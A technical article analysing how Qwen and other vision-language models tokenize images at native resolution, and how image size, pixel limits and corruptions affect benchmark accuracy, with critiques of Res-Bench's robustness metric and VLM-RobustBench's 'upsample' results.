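Alibaba's Qwen models encode the whole image at close to its original size, which avoids the cuts and enlargements of tiling. The letters on the A4 page then reach the encoder at full height, but blur and noise also reach it at full size. Small images get far fewer tokens than in earlier designs, which causes a new kind of failure.

### How an image of any size becomes tokens

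The original Qwen-VL resized every image to the same size. Its successor, described in *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai et al., 2024), accepts a grid of any size. The software first rounds each side of the image to a multiple of 28 pixels. This changes the A4 page from 1654×2339 to 1652×2352 pixels, so r is almost exactly 1 and the 10-point type stays 28 pixels high.

The encoder divides the page into 118×168 patches of 14×14 pixels. A small network then joins the vectors of each 2×2 block of patches and compresses them into one visual token, which leaves 59×84 = 4,956 tokens. A 224×224 image gives 64 tokens, or 66 with the two that mark the start and end of the image.

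To represent each patch's position, Qwen2-VL's encoder rotates parts of the patch's vectors by angles proportional to its row and column. When the network compares a patch in row m with one in row n, the result depends on the difference between the angles, and therefore on m − n. The same rule works for a grid of any size, whereas LLaVA-1.5's encoder uses learned position codes for a fixed grid.

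The language model also numbers the visual tokens by row and column. When Wang and colleagues compared this with sequential numbering in a small model, scores on four tests of documents, charts and text differed by at most half a point. Any large difference in reading performance must therefore have another cause.

### What changed in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL

Encoding a whole page takes a lot of computation. If every patch exchanges information with every other, the A4 page's 19,824 patches form 393 million pairs in each layer of the encoder. To reduce this computation, 28 of the 32 encoder layers in Qwen2.5-VL compare patches only within windows of 112×112 pixels, according to *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Each window is a little over three lines high on the A4 page.

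Window borders can cut words just as tile borders do, but the other four layers attend across the whole page, so the encoder can still join the halves. Alibaba trained this encoder from scratch on images at their native resolutions, whereas it built Qwen2-VL's encoder from an existing one with fixed position codes.

Qwen2.5-VL gives an object's position in pixels, whereas Qwen2-VL used a scale from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image. A tester who shrinks an image for Qwen2.5-VL must therefore also rescale the correct positions.

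Qwen3-VL uses a different encoder, SigLIP-2. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba continued training the encoder on images of varying sizes. The language model also receives features from several layers of the encoder, not just the last.

The patches grew from 14 to 16 pixels, so each token now covers 32×32 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an 896×896 image becomes 784 tokens, compared with 1,024 in Qwen2.5-VL. The letters on the A4 page are still 28 pixels high, but the page yields 23% fewer tokens.

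The table shows the number of visual tokens for several images when no pixel limit applies:

| Image (pixels) | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 576 | 4 | 4 |
| 224×224 | 576 | 64 | 49 |
| 640×480 | 576 | 391 | 300 |
| 1024×1024 | 576 | 1,369 | 1,024 |
| A4 page, 1654×2339 | 576 | 4,956 | 3,796 |

### Full-width blur and small images

A 3-pixel blur on the A4 page is still 3 pixels wide when the page reaches a Qwen encoder, and noise of 0.10 is also unchanged. Because Qwen can read the clean page, its accuracy can also fall further than LLaVA-1.5's.

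Small images have a different problem, because Qwen2.5-VL represents their detail with far fewer tokens than models that enlarge them. LLaVA-1.5 enlarges a 224×224 photograph to 336×336, so each token covers about 9×9 source pixels, compared with 28×28 in Qwen2.5-VL. A 400×300 photograph gets 154 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 3,328 under InternVL's tiling rule.

Rounding also distorts very small images. For example, a printed label cropped to 100×40 pixels is resized to 112×28, the nearest multiples of 28. This makes the label 12% wider and 30% shorter, and the language model receives all of it in four tokens.

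Shrinking an image tests different things in Qwen and InternVL models, because both lose detail but usually only Qwen also loses tokens. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) resized the images of four benchmarks so that the longer side ranged from 224 to 2048 pixels. Over this range, the number of tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL grew by a factor of 34 to 88. In three InternVL series, the median factor was only 1.22, because the number of tiles stayed the same for 70.2% of the questions.

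### How pixel limits bring resizing back

Liu and colleagues' *One Patch Doesn't Fit All* describes native-resolution preprocessing as a search for the closest permitted size whose pixel count is between a minimum and a maximum. The software enlarges images below the minimum and shrinks those above the maximum. Users can change both limits, usually to save memory, and the model's answer does not show that the image was resized.

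*Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) tested the Qwen2-VL series with a minimum of 256×28×28 pixels, which corresponds to 256 tokens. The maximum ranged from 256 to 426 tokens, depending on how many images a question contained. These limits would shrink the type on the A4 page to 6 to 8 pixels high, and the strokes of an e would merge.

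When the minimum and maximum are both set to 256 tokens, every image gets about the same number, and the model no longer works at native resolution in any useful sense. A 224×224 photograph is enlarged to 448×448, which widens a 3-pixel blur to 6 pixels. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the limits were 100 and 16,384 tokens, so the A4 page would have kept its size. Two evaluations of the same Qwen2-VL model on the same page can therefore differ by a factor of four in letter height.

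Limits may also have affected the study by Zhao and colleagues, who left each model's preprocessing unchanged. When the longer side of an image grows from 224 to 2048 pixels, its area grows by a factor of about 84. The smallest increase in token count among the Qwen models was only a factor of 34, which suggests that a limit took effect for some of them. Zhao and colleagues recorded the token count for every question, so readers can see such an effect.

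The same pixel limit also allows fewer tokens in Qwen3-VL than in Qwen2.5-VL, because each Qwen3-VL token covers a larger area. For example, a maximum of 1,280×28×28 pixels allows 1,280 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL but 980 in Qwen3-VL.

### Qwen2-VL's test of fixed and variable token counts

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL with four fixed numbers of tokens per image and with a variable number. In the fixed tests, they resized each image without changing its proportions. The last column gives the height that 10-point type on the A4 page would have at each setting.

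| Tokens per image | InfographicVQA | RealWorldQA | OCRBench (of 1,000) | MMMU | 10-point type (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.85 | 56.47 | 572 | 53.33 | 3 |
| 576 | 65.72 | 65.88 | 828 | 52.78 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 74.99 | 69.54 | 824 | 52.89 | 16 |
| 3,136 | 77.27 | 70.59 | 786 | 53.44 | 22 |
| Variable, 1,924 on average | 75.89 | 70.07 | 866 | 53.44 | 28 |

The model was robust to image size only where the smaller image still contained the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the image size causes only "small perturbations in performance". This is true of MMMU, whose college-level problems seem to depend more on reasoning than on fine detail. It is also roughly true of RealWorldQA, a test about everyday photographs, from 576 tokens up. On InfographicVQA, however, the score at 64 tokens is little more than a third of the score at 3,136.

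The best fixed setting also differed between tests. At 3,136 tokens per image, the model scored slightly higher on InfographicVQA and RealWorldQA than with a variable number of tokens, but it answered 80 fewer OCRBench questions correctly. OCRBench contains many tiny images, which this setting enlarges greatly.

Wang and colleagues examined enlargement separately by raising the minimum number of pixels. Moderate enlargement improved scores on InfographicVQA, OCRBench and HallusionBench (a test of visual illusions and false descriptions), but the OCRBench score fell sharply when the minimum was too high. They suggest, without having tested either explanation, that the gains come from the extra computation and that the drop occurs because extremely enlarged images are unlike those in the training data. In a later comparison with tiling, NVIDIA also found that enlarging images helped on OCRBench.

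### How errors fall as images grow

The newer study by Zhao and colleagues covers 26 models, eight of them Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted the share of wrong answers, L, with the formula

L = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the size of the language model and R is the number of visual tokens. The constant e is the error that would remain if both grew without limit. Zhao and colleagues fitted the other constants separately for each model series and benchmark.

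For the Qwen models, the median β was 0.17, so doubling the number of tokens removes about 11% of the error that depends on them, and multiplying it by 84 removes about half. In separate fits for different kinds of questions, using all the model series together, e was close to zero for most questions about text. These fits imply that a large enough model with enough tokens would make almost no reading errors, though this extrapolates well beyond the models tested. For reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images, e was 0.78, so larger inputs would help little.

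The exponents do not show whether extra tokens or extra detail caused the improvement. In InternVL, the tiles gain detail while the number of tokens barely changes, so in the fit a few extra tokens account for a large improvement. This is why most of InternVL's values of β reached the upper bound of the search. In Qwen, tokens and detail increase together, and separating their effects requires a test in which every model receives the same detail.

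### The same 64×64 pixels in three models

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to such a test. Its benchmark, ContraSense, consists of generated 1024×1024 images that contradict common sense, such as a black banana or a cat taller than the surrounding buildings. The researchers removed images in which the answer depended on small or secondary objects.

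Each image has six multiple-choice questions, on the type, colour and number of the objects, whether they are unusual, how they relate to each other, and what is most out of place. The measure, Contra-Acc, gives an image the lowest of its six scores and averages the result over all images:

Contra-Acc = (1/N) Σ min(pᵢ₁, …, pᵢ₆)

N is the number of images, and pᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answers question j about image i correctly and 0 if not. An image counts only if all six answers are right. With five options per question, random guessing would get all six right for about 0.006% of images.

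On full-size images, GPT-4.1 scored 60.03%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 54.02% and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision 37.55%. Lin and colleagues then shrank the images in steps. Qwen's score fell the most, to 8.68% at 64×64 pixels. Llama's score declined more gradually, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

The measure makes Qwen's loss look larger than accuracy on single questions would. If all six questions were equally hard and the errors independent, 54.02% would correspond to 90% correct answers per question and 8.68% to 67%. These figures are rough because real errors are not independent. The scoring software also counted any reply without an option letter as answer A, so a reply that the image was too small to judge would usually have been marked wrong.

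All three models received the same 64×64 source pixels, and GPT-4.1's score stayed stable, so the small images must still have contained most of the information it needed. Missing detail is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Qwen lost 45 points. EVA also lost little accuracy at 64 pixels in Pathak and colleagues' tests, where software enlarged the images first.

Lin and colleagues do not report their pixel limits, but if no higher minimum applied, Qwen received each image in four tokens instead of 1,369. They too suspect that too few tokens caused the drop. They attribute Llama's slower decline to training at a fixed size, and GPT-4.1's stability to training on images of many sizes with varied alterations. These explanations are speculative, because the three models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4.1.

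Lin and colleagues did not test whether Qwen's score recovers when the 64×64 images are enlarged to 1024×1024 before the model receives them. The enlarged images would contain no new information but would again produce 1,369 tokens, so a recovery would show that preprocessing had caused much of the loss. The paper gives an exact score only for Qwen at 64×64. The Res-Bench tests of Qwen2.5-VL at twelve resolutions provide more detail about intermediate sizes.

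### Smaller patches for smaller images

Liu and colleagues tested a similar idea by changing the size of the patches instead of the image. They converted Qwen2.5-VL to patch sizes from 7 to 42 pixels without further training, by recalculating the weights that turn a patch into a vector. With the new weights, a 7-pixel patch of an image gives about the same vector as the corresponding 14-pixel patch of that image at twice the size. Using smaller patches is therefore nearly equivalent to enlarging the image.

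On MME, smaller patches worked better for small inputs and larger patches for large ones. The small inputs contained the same pixels regardless of patch size, so some of the errors on them came from dividing the image too coarsely.

The best patch size also depended on the content, and was smaller for documents than for photographs of the same size. Liu and colleagues therefore chose it for each image with the formula

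patch size = 14 × (side/896)^0.5 × (0.2/d)^0.3

The side can be the image's shorter side in pixels. The density d measures how much the encoder's early features change when the image shrinks to half its size, so it is higher for a page of text than for a clear sky. A 224-pixel image with a density of 0.2 gets 7-pixel patches, which produce 256 tokens instead of 64.

This method helped most on OCRBench, where images range from 56×56 to 1344×1344 pixels. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered 24 more of the 1,000 questions correctly, and the 7-billion version answered 34 more. Ovis2.5-2B, another native-resolution model, answered 108 more. On DocVQA and InfographicVQA, the smaller Qwen model gained less than a point.

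Liu and colleagues also varied the pixel limits from 112×112 to 3584×3584. All four native-resolution models they tested did worse at both ends of the range, and adaptive patches made the scores more stable. The researchers call the fixed patch size the main cause of the instability, but they attribute the losses on charts and documents at low limits to detail destroyed by resizing. At the highest limits, the software must enlarge most ordinary benchmark images, so the losses there do not show how the models would handle a scan with 3584×3584 pixels of real detail.

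## Res-Bench and the effect of image size on accuracy

*Res-Bench*, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests models with the same questions about the same images at twelve sizes. It measures the combined effect of lost detail and, in native-resolution models, fewer tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that native-resolution models score higher than tiled ones but are less robust to changes in size. Their data only partly support this, because doing well on large images itself worsens a model's robustness score.

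### Twelve versions of each image

Li and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2025 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026. They took questions from 13 existing benchmarks and kept only those with images more than 1344 pixels wide and high. They also removed questions that both GPT-4o and a large InternVL2.5 model could answer without the image. This reduced 69,840 candidates to 2,868, from which human reviewers chose 1,200.

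The questions test six abilities, with 200 questions each:

- coarse perception (the style or scene of a whole image)
- fine-grained perception (the properties, positions and number of objects)
- instance reasoning (comparing objects and judging their spatial relations)
- logical reasoning (charts, diagrams and science)
- mathematics
- reading text

Li and colleagues resized each image to make versions whose longer side ranged from 112 to 1344 pixels in steps of 112. On the A4 page, 10-point type would be 16 pixels high in the largest version and little more than 1 pixel in the smallest. The strokes of an e would merge in versions less than about 780 pixels high.

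Even the largest version is smaller than the original image. Qwen2.5-VL would encode the A4 page as 1,632 tokens instead of 4,956, so the benchmark leaves out the sizes at which native resolution should help most with documents. This limit barely affects InternVL2.5, because its tile grid for the page is also 1344 pixels high. Li and colleagues list the lack of 4K and 8K images as a limitation.

They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models read. The table gives the share of correct answers at five of the twelve sizes:

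| Model | Design | 112 | 224 | 448 | 896 | 1344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native | 0.362 | 0.445 | 0.532 | 0.598 | 0.599 |
| Kimi-VL | Native | 0.369 | 0.415 | 0.512 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiles | 0.420 | 0.489 | 0.515 | 0.537 | 0.538 |
| InternVL2.5 | Tiles | 0.403 | 0.460 | 0.533 | 0.557 | 0.556 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Tiles | 0.363 | 0.436 | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.585 |
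| mPLUG-Owl3 | Fixed | 0.333 | 0.355 | 0.380 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| GPT-4o | Hosted | 0.423 | 0.474 | 0.510 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Hosted | 0.420 | 0.482 | 0.571 | 0.596 | 0.595 |

Accuracy rose quickly at small image sizes and then levelled off. Qwen2.5-VL gained 0.203 between 112 and 560 pixels, but only 0.034 between 560 and 1344.

### How much of the gain comes from reading

Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of all the models for each ability. The line for coarse perception is 0.7214 + 0.000017 × pixels, and the line for reading is 0.2610 + 0.000372 × pixels. From the smallest size to the largest, the coarse perception line rises by 0.02 and the reading line by 0.46. The lines for the other four abilities rise only slightly, and the scores often go up and down between neighbouring sizes.

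Kimi-VL's score on questions about documents rose steeply up to 784 pixels and then much more slowly, a pattern that a straight-line fit hides. It scored 0.059 at 112 pixels, 0.343 at 336, 0.606 at 448, 0.841 at 784 and 0.905 at 1344. On questions about the scene in a photograph, its score was 0.750 at 112 pixels and 0.820 at 1344.

Reading makes up a sixth of the questions but accounts for about half of the overall gain. Its share, calculated from the scores and question counts for each type of task, is 46% for MiniCPM-o 2.6, 55% for Kimi-VL and 63% for GPT-4o. The average loss from shrinking images therefore depends heavily on how many questions involve text, and the same models would look much more robust on a benchmark of photographs than on one of scanned forms.

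Scoring adds to the contrast. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but Li and colleagues score reading by exact word matches, so a guess rarely scores well. In mathematics, they accept an answer if the correct number appears anywhere in the model's output, so a wrong solution can count as correct by accident.

On documents at 112 pixels, GPT-4o scored 0.209 and Kimi-VL scored 0.059. Both received the same source pixels, so lost detail doesn't explain the whole drop in reading accuracy. GPT-4o may have read more of the text or been better at guessing likely words.

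### What the robustness measure counts

Li and colleagues measure robustness with the Absolute Continuous Error (ACE), which adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes:

ACE = |A₂ − A₁| + |A₃ − A₂| + … + |A₁₂ − A₁₁|

A₁ is the accuracy at 112 pixels and A₁₂ is the accuracy at 1344. A lower ACE is supposed to mean a more robust model. A related measure, the Relative Continuous Error (RCE), divides ACE by the model's average accuracy.

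If accuracy never falls as the images grow, the sum is simply A₁₂ − A₁, the model's total gain. Each fall adds twice its size to ACE, once on the way down and once when accuracy climbs back. Therefore

ACE = (A₁₂ − A₁) + 2 × (sum of all falls)

Only the second term measures erratic behaviour. The table separates the two, with small differences due to rounding:

| Model | ACE | Total gain | Part due to falls |
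|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.299 | 0.237 | 0.062 |
| Kimi-VL | 0.226 | 0.204 | 0.022 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.159 | 0.118 | 0.041 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.017 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.026 |

Qwen2.5-VL has the worst ACE, but about four fifths of that score comes from accuracy gains on larger images. MiniCPM-o 2.6's accuracy never fell as the images grew, yet its ACE is worse than LLaVA-OneVision's. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched or beat LLaVA-OneVision at every size except 224 pixels, but its ACE and RCE are both worse.

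As in Pathak and colleagues' tests, a weak model can look robust. Li and colleagues make this point about mPLUG-Owl3, which has the lowest ACE and by far the lowest accuracy. (Some of its errors may have nothing to do with image size. It scored only 0.090 on image style at 224 pixels, although the published example of these questions offers just two answers.) But the same objection applies to the other models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which Li and colleagues tested separately, preprocesses images in the same way as the Qwen2.5-VL in the main test. It appears more robust, with an ACE of 0.224 compared with 0.299, but its average accuracy is lower, at 0.486 compared with 0.547.

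Li and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation between image size and accuracy, and treat higher values as better. The correlation is 1 if accuracy rises with every increase in size, however small the gains. This conflicts with ACE, which is best when accuracy doesn't change. For a model with nearly constant accuracy, the correlation depends mostly on chance. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about scenes was between 0.77 and 0.83 at every size, and its correlation was −0.175.

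### Whether the falls are more than chance

With 1,200 questions and an accuracy of 0.6, the standard error of a score is √(0.6 × 0.4/1200), or 0.014. The difference between scores at two image sizes is more precise than the difference between two independent scores would be, because the model answers the same questions at both sizes. If a tenth of the answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.1/1200), or about 0.009.

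Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell twice, by 0.021 between 1008 and 1120 pixels and by 0.010 between 1232 and 1344. The first fall is a little over two of these standard errors and the second about one. The eight models together have 88 steps between neighbouring sizes, so one fall as large as the first would not be surprising. Under the same assumption, if a model's true accuracy were constant over six sizes, chance alone would add about 0.036 to its ACE. Most values in the last column of the table are no larger than that.

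GPT-4o's scores show roughly how large these chance effects can be. OpenAI's rule for high detail resizes a 4:3 photograph to 1024×768 pixels whether its longer side was 1120, 1232 or 1344 pixels, so many images must have been nearly identical across the three largest test versions after resizing. GPT-4o's score on science questions still went from 0.444 to 0.383 and then to 0.494. The last change corresponds to 9 of 81 questions. Li and colleagues ran the hosted models only once but averaged three runs for open models whose answers vary.

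### Comparing native resolution with tiles

The scores at individual sizes are more informative than ACE. At 112 pixels, both native-resolution models did worse than InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. InternVL's tiling rule would enlarge a 112-pixel version of the A4 page and encode it as 1,792 tokens, while Qwen2.5-VL would receive 12 tokens if no higher minimum applied. By 336 pixels, the gap had closed for Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 0.504, compared with 0.498 for InternVL2.5 and 0.505 for LLaVA-OneVision. Its disadvantage is therefore limited mainly to images of 224 pixels or less.

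MiniCPM-o 2.6 is an exception. It uses tiles, but at 112 pixels it scored about the same as the native-resolution models. Its best score, 0.585, is higher than Kimi-VL's 0.573. Among these five open models, only Qwen2.5-VL supports the claim that native resolution produces a higher peak score.

LLaVA-OneVision's low peak also seems to have causes other than tiling. On questions that ask for particular information from a document, it scored 0.357 at 1344 pixels, while InternVL2.5, which also uses tiles, scored 0.689 and Kimi-VL scored 0.766.

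The models also differ in their language models and training data, and Li and colleagues don't give the sizes of the open models in the main test. *LLaVA-UHD v3* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put the encoders of Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL into otherwise similar models and trained them on the same data. At 1024 pixels, the model with Qwen2.5-VL's encoder averaged 66.3 on six general benchmarks, and the one with Kimi-VL's averaged 66.9. In *Res-Bench*, Qwen2.5-VL led Kimi-VL by nearly 5 percentage points at 1008 pixels. That lead may therefore come from the language model or the training data, although the six benchmarks involve less reading than *Res-Bench* does.

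Two more controlled tests, by overlapping teams at Tsinghua University, reached opposite conclusions about native resolution and tiles. Sun and colleagues trained both designs with the same encoder and language model, at up to about 1008×1008 pixels. On general benchmarks, native resolution averaged 69.6% and tiles averaged 67.5%. On ShapeGrid, a set of artificial images that tests position, distance, area and counting, native resolution scored 73.6% and tiles scored 62.6%.

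Each shape in ShapeGrid fits inside one tile, so cutting shapes apart did not cause the loss on these questions. In a further test, the tiled model made more mistakes about shapes directly above, below, left or right of the centre than about shapes in the corners. This suggests that it had trouble relating the contents of neighbouring tiles. But the tiled model had less practice with tiles than the native model had with original-size images. In the first training stage, with 4.3 million examples, the tiled model received only a 336-pixel thumbnail of each image, while the native model received the original size. The tiled model learned to use tiles only in the second stage, which had 858,000 examples.

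*LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a small advantage for tiles. Each comparison kept the encoder, language model, training data and total token budget the same, and the comparisons covered two amounts of training data and two levels of token compression. Tiles with a thumbnail scored 0.5 to 1.7 points higher on average over eight benchmarks, and 3.6 to 5.5 points higher on OCRBench. Tiles still led by 1.3 to 1.4 points on average with Kimi-VL's encoder, which was trained on images at native resolution.

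Fang and colleagues suggest that an encoder can focus on fine patterns when it processes each tile separately. Tiling's advantage on OCRBench may also come from enlarging the images. Their rule for whole images sets only an upper limit on size, so small images may have reached the encoder without being enlarged. In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL*, enlarging whole images to the tiled size removed the tiled model's lead on OCRBench.

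Neither design had a large or consistent lead on ordinary benchmarks in these experiments, and none of the experiments tested the same images at a range of smaller sizes. The claim that native resolution is less robust therefore rests on the lower accuracy of two models on very small images in *Res-Bench*.

### Adding blank pixels or invented detail

Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of having fewer tokens from that of having less detail. They surrounded the 224-pixel and 448-pixel images with blank pixels, which adds tokens but no information. In another test, they enlarged the images with DiffIR, a super-resolution program. They do not name the model used in these tests, but its scores on the unchanged images match those of Qwen2.5-VL.

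| Input | From 224 pixels | From 448 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.445 | 0.532 |
| Best result with padding | 0.453 (at 672) | 0.553 (at 896) |
| Padded to 1344 | 0.440 | 0.525 |
| Super-resolution to twice the size | 0.473 | 0.558 |
| Super-resolution to four times the size | 0.478 | not tested |
| Real image at twice the size | 0.532 | 0.598 |

Padding had little effect. Padding a square 224-pixel image to 672 pixels raises its token count in Qwen2.5-VL from 64 to 576. The score rose by only 0.008, or about 10 of the 1,200 questions, which could easily be chance. The gain of 0.021 from padding 448-pixel images is less likely to be chance, but it is the best of six results. Li and colleagues suggest that moderate padding makes the model rely more on the image, while too much blank space distracts it, but the differences are too small to establish either effect.

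All the added tokens cover blank space, so this test does not show whether the model divides small pictures too coarsely.

Super-resolution spreads the picture itself over more tokens, and it raised the model's score on 224-pixel images from 0.445 to 0.473. The model scored 0.532 on real 448-pixel images, which have the same number of tokens as images enlarged to that size from 224 pixels. Super-resolution therefore closed about a third of the gap between the two sizes. The remaining 0.059 reflects real detail that the program did not restore and any false detail that it added. Pathak and colleagues found that super-resolution made CLIP-type models less accurate, but their images were only 16 pixels a side and so gave the programs much less detail to use.

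The invented detail may not explain the whole gain, because the larger picture also has four times as many tokens. Li and colleagues did not test enlarging the picture without adding detail, which would have separated the two effects.

Liu and colleagues did test plain resizing while developing adaptive patches, by resizing all images to fit a range of 896 to 1344 pixels. SAIL-VL-2B, a native-resolution model, answered 39 more of the 1,000 OCRBench questions correctly than at the original sizes, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered 18 fewer. Both models did slightly worse on DocVQA, where the 1344-pixel limit probably shrank many pages. Plain enlargement doesn't help every model, and these results don't show how much it would have helped in *Res-Bench*.

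### Training on all twelve sizes

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on spatial reasoning questions about 628 images, each at all twelve sizes. Its average accuracy on *Res-Bench* rose from 0.486 to 0.508. All of the net gain came from instance reasoning, the ability closest to the training questions, which rose from 0.454 to 0.607. Mathematics also improved, by 0.029, but reading stayed at 0.540 and the other three abilities declined by 0.008 to 0.024.

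The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Overall ACE hardly changed, from 0.224 to 0.220. RCE, which is ACE divided by average accuracy, fell from 0.461 to 0.433, but mostly because accuracy rose. RCE improved for four abilities and worsened for coarse perception and reading. Even for instance reasoning, where RCE fell from 0.539 to 0.478, ACE rose from about 0.245 to 0.290 when calculated by multiplying RCE by accuracy. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on the same images at a single size, so the improvement may come from practice with spatial questions rather than from the variety of sizes.

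## VLM-RobustBench and its large "upsample" losses

*Res-Bench* changed only image size. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also tests blur, noise, compression and many other kinds of damage, on newer models. The largest losses, up to 34 percentage points, came from "upsample", which enlarges the image. The pattern of losses suggests that the test cropped away most of the enlarged image. This explanation fits the pattern better than the researchers' conclusion that models are fragile to resampling, the recalculation of pixels that every resize involves. If their conclusion is right, ordinary preprocessing could be a major cause of errors.

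### 49 alterations and 133 settings

The benchmark has 49 alterations. Forty-two come in three strengths (low, mid and high) and seven, such as flipping the image, have only one, which gives 133 settings. The March 2026 version tests 11 open models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo2, the successor to Molmo. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and has the same main findings. The detailed figures below come from the March version. Except where noted, they cover the nine models that answered directly with a letter and exclude the two that wrote out their reasoning first.

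The questions come from MMBench and MMMU-Pro. To save computation, the researchers used a fifth of each, or 869 and 532 questions. (The published MMMU-Pro scores are all multiples of 1/324, to within rounding, so it seems that only 324 questions counted.)

On unaltered MMBench images, the nine models scored between 85.3% and 90.7%. The table gives the percentage points that each family lost on average at the strongest setting:

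| Alteration, strongest setting | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsample | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic transform (warps the image) | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.4 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| Pixelate | 6.1 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Downsample | 4.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

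JPEG compression at quality 20, which leaves visible blocks, lowered Qwen3-VL's score by only 0.3 points and InternVL3.5's by 0.6. Glass blur at its mildest setting lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average. The researchers infer from such contrasts that visible damage to an image is a poor predictor of how much a model's score will drop.

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of settings. In the code for ImageNet-C, JPEG quality goes from 25 at severity 1 down to 7 at severity 5, so quality 20 falls between severities 1 and 2. VLM-RobustBench's strongest Gaussian noise, 0.10, also falls between those two levels, but its strongest pixelation is coarser than ImageNet-C's severity 5. Because "high" means mild damage for some alterations and extreme damage for others, comparing them at that setting is weak evidence of which kind of damage models handle worst.

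### Whether "upsample" crops the image

"Upsample" enlarges the image by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6, depending on the strength. The March paper does not specify what happens next. The software may crop the enlarged image back to the original dimensions, as many image-augmentation programs do, or pass on the larger image.

Cropping would leave 1/scale² of the picture's area:

| Scale | Area left if cropped | Average loss on MMBench (points) |
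|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 11% | 15.7 |
| 6 | 3% | 30.7 |

If the software does not crop, a 400×300 photograph becomes 2400×1800 pixels at scale 6. Gemma 3's preprocessing resizes both the original and the enlarged version to 896×896, so the encoder receives nearly the same pixels, perhaps a little smoother for the enlarged version. InternVL chooses its grid by shape, so both versions get a grid four tiles wide and three high. The enlargement should have made almost no difference to these two families, yet they lost 32.1 and 30.6 points.

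Of the three, only Qwen3-VL would receive a very different input, because its token count would rise from 108 to 4,200. Wang and colleagues found that extreme enlargement can do harm when they enlarged the small images in OCRBench for Qwen2-VL. Without cropping, Qwen3-VL should therefore have lost much more than Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, but it lost the least of the four families.

The losses are also unusually similar across the nine models, ranging from 26.3 to 33.9 points. In contrast, Gemma 3 lost two and a half times as much as Qwen3-VL to shot noise. One would expect similar losses from missing content, because the encoder's design makes no difference when a question is about a dog at the edge of the photograph and the dog is gone.

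VLM-RobustBench also tested the models without any image, and accuracy on MMBench fell by 46.7 points on average. The strongest "upsample", which crops the image to 3% of its area, therefore removed about two thirds of what the image contributes to the score. A small piece from the centre can still show the colours, the texture and part of the main object, so it is plausible that the remaining third survived.

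Other ways to write such a function fit the results less well. Enlarging the image and then shrinking the whole image back to its original size would be almost harmless. Shrinking it to a sixth of its size and then enlarging it would remove fine detail, much as "downsample" does at its strongest setting of 0.15, where scores fell by between 4.9 and 9.7 points.

Cropping is therefore the most likely explanation, but this remains an inference. The researchers have said that they will release their code, which would show whether the images were cropped. Their summary for general readers counts resizing among the "mild changes" that confuse models, which may be fair for a resize that keeps the whole picture but not for a crop that removes 97% of it.

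A similar step once went unnoticed in RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers. It resized ImageNet-C images to 256×256 pixels and then cropped them to 224×224, although they were already that size. This made each image 14% wider and taller, then cut off 23% of its area. The maintainers removed the step in May 2022, and the ranking of the models changed.

### What remains without "upsample"

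VLM-RobustBench calls a loss of more than 10 points catastrophic. It counts 58 such losses on MMBench across all combinations of model and setting, and attributes 38 of them (65.5%) to nine alterations that resample or distort the image. "Upsample" accounts for 18 of the 38, because all nine models lost more than 10 points at both the middle and the highest strength. Without "upsample", 40 losses remain, and the other eight alterations account for 20 of them. That is a large share for eight alterations out of 48, so models do seem sensitive to distorted shapes.

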